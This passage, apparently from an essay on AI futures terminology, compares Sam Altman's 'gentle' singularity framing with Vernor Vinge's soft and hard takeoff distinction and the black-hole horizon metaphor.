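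Altman uses the researchers' terms much as they do. The takeoff is a transition that has begun, and superintelligence is a kind of system that does not exist yet. The black hole comparison fits less well. Someone can cross a black hole's horizon without noticing, which suits a change that has not felt strange, but Vinge's comparison was about being unable to see ahead, and Altman was telling his readers what to expect. "Gentle" also rules out the hard takeoff that Atkins thought would best justify the name "singularity". Altman was describing what Vinge in 2005 called a soft takeoff, but that term would presumably have meant little to most of his readers as a title.
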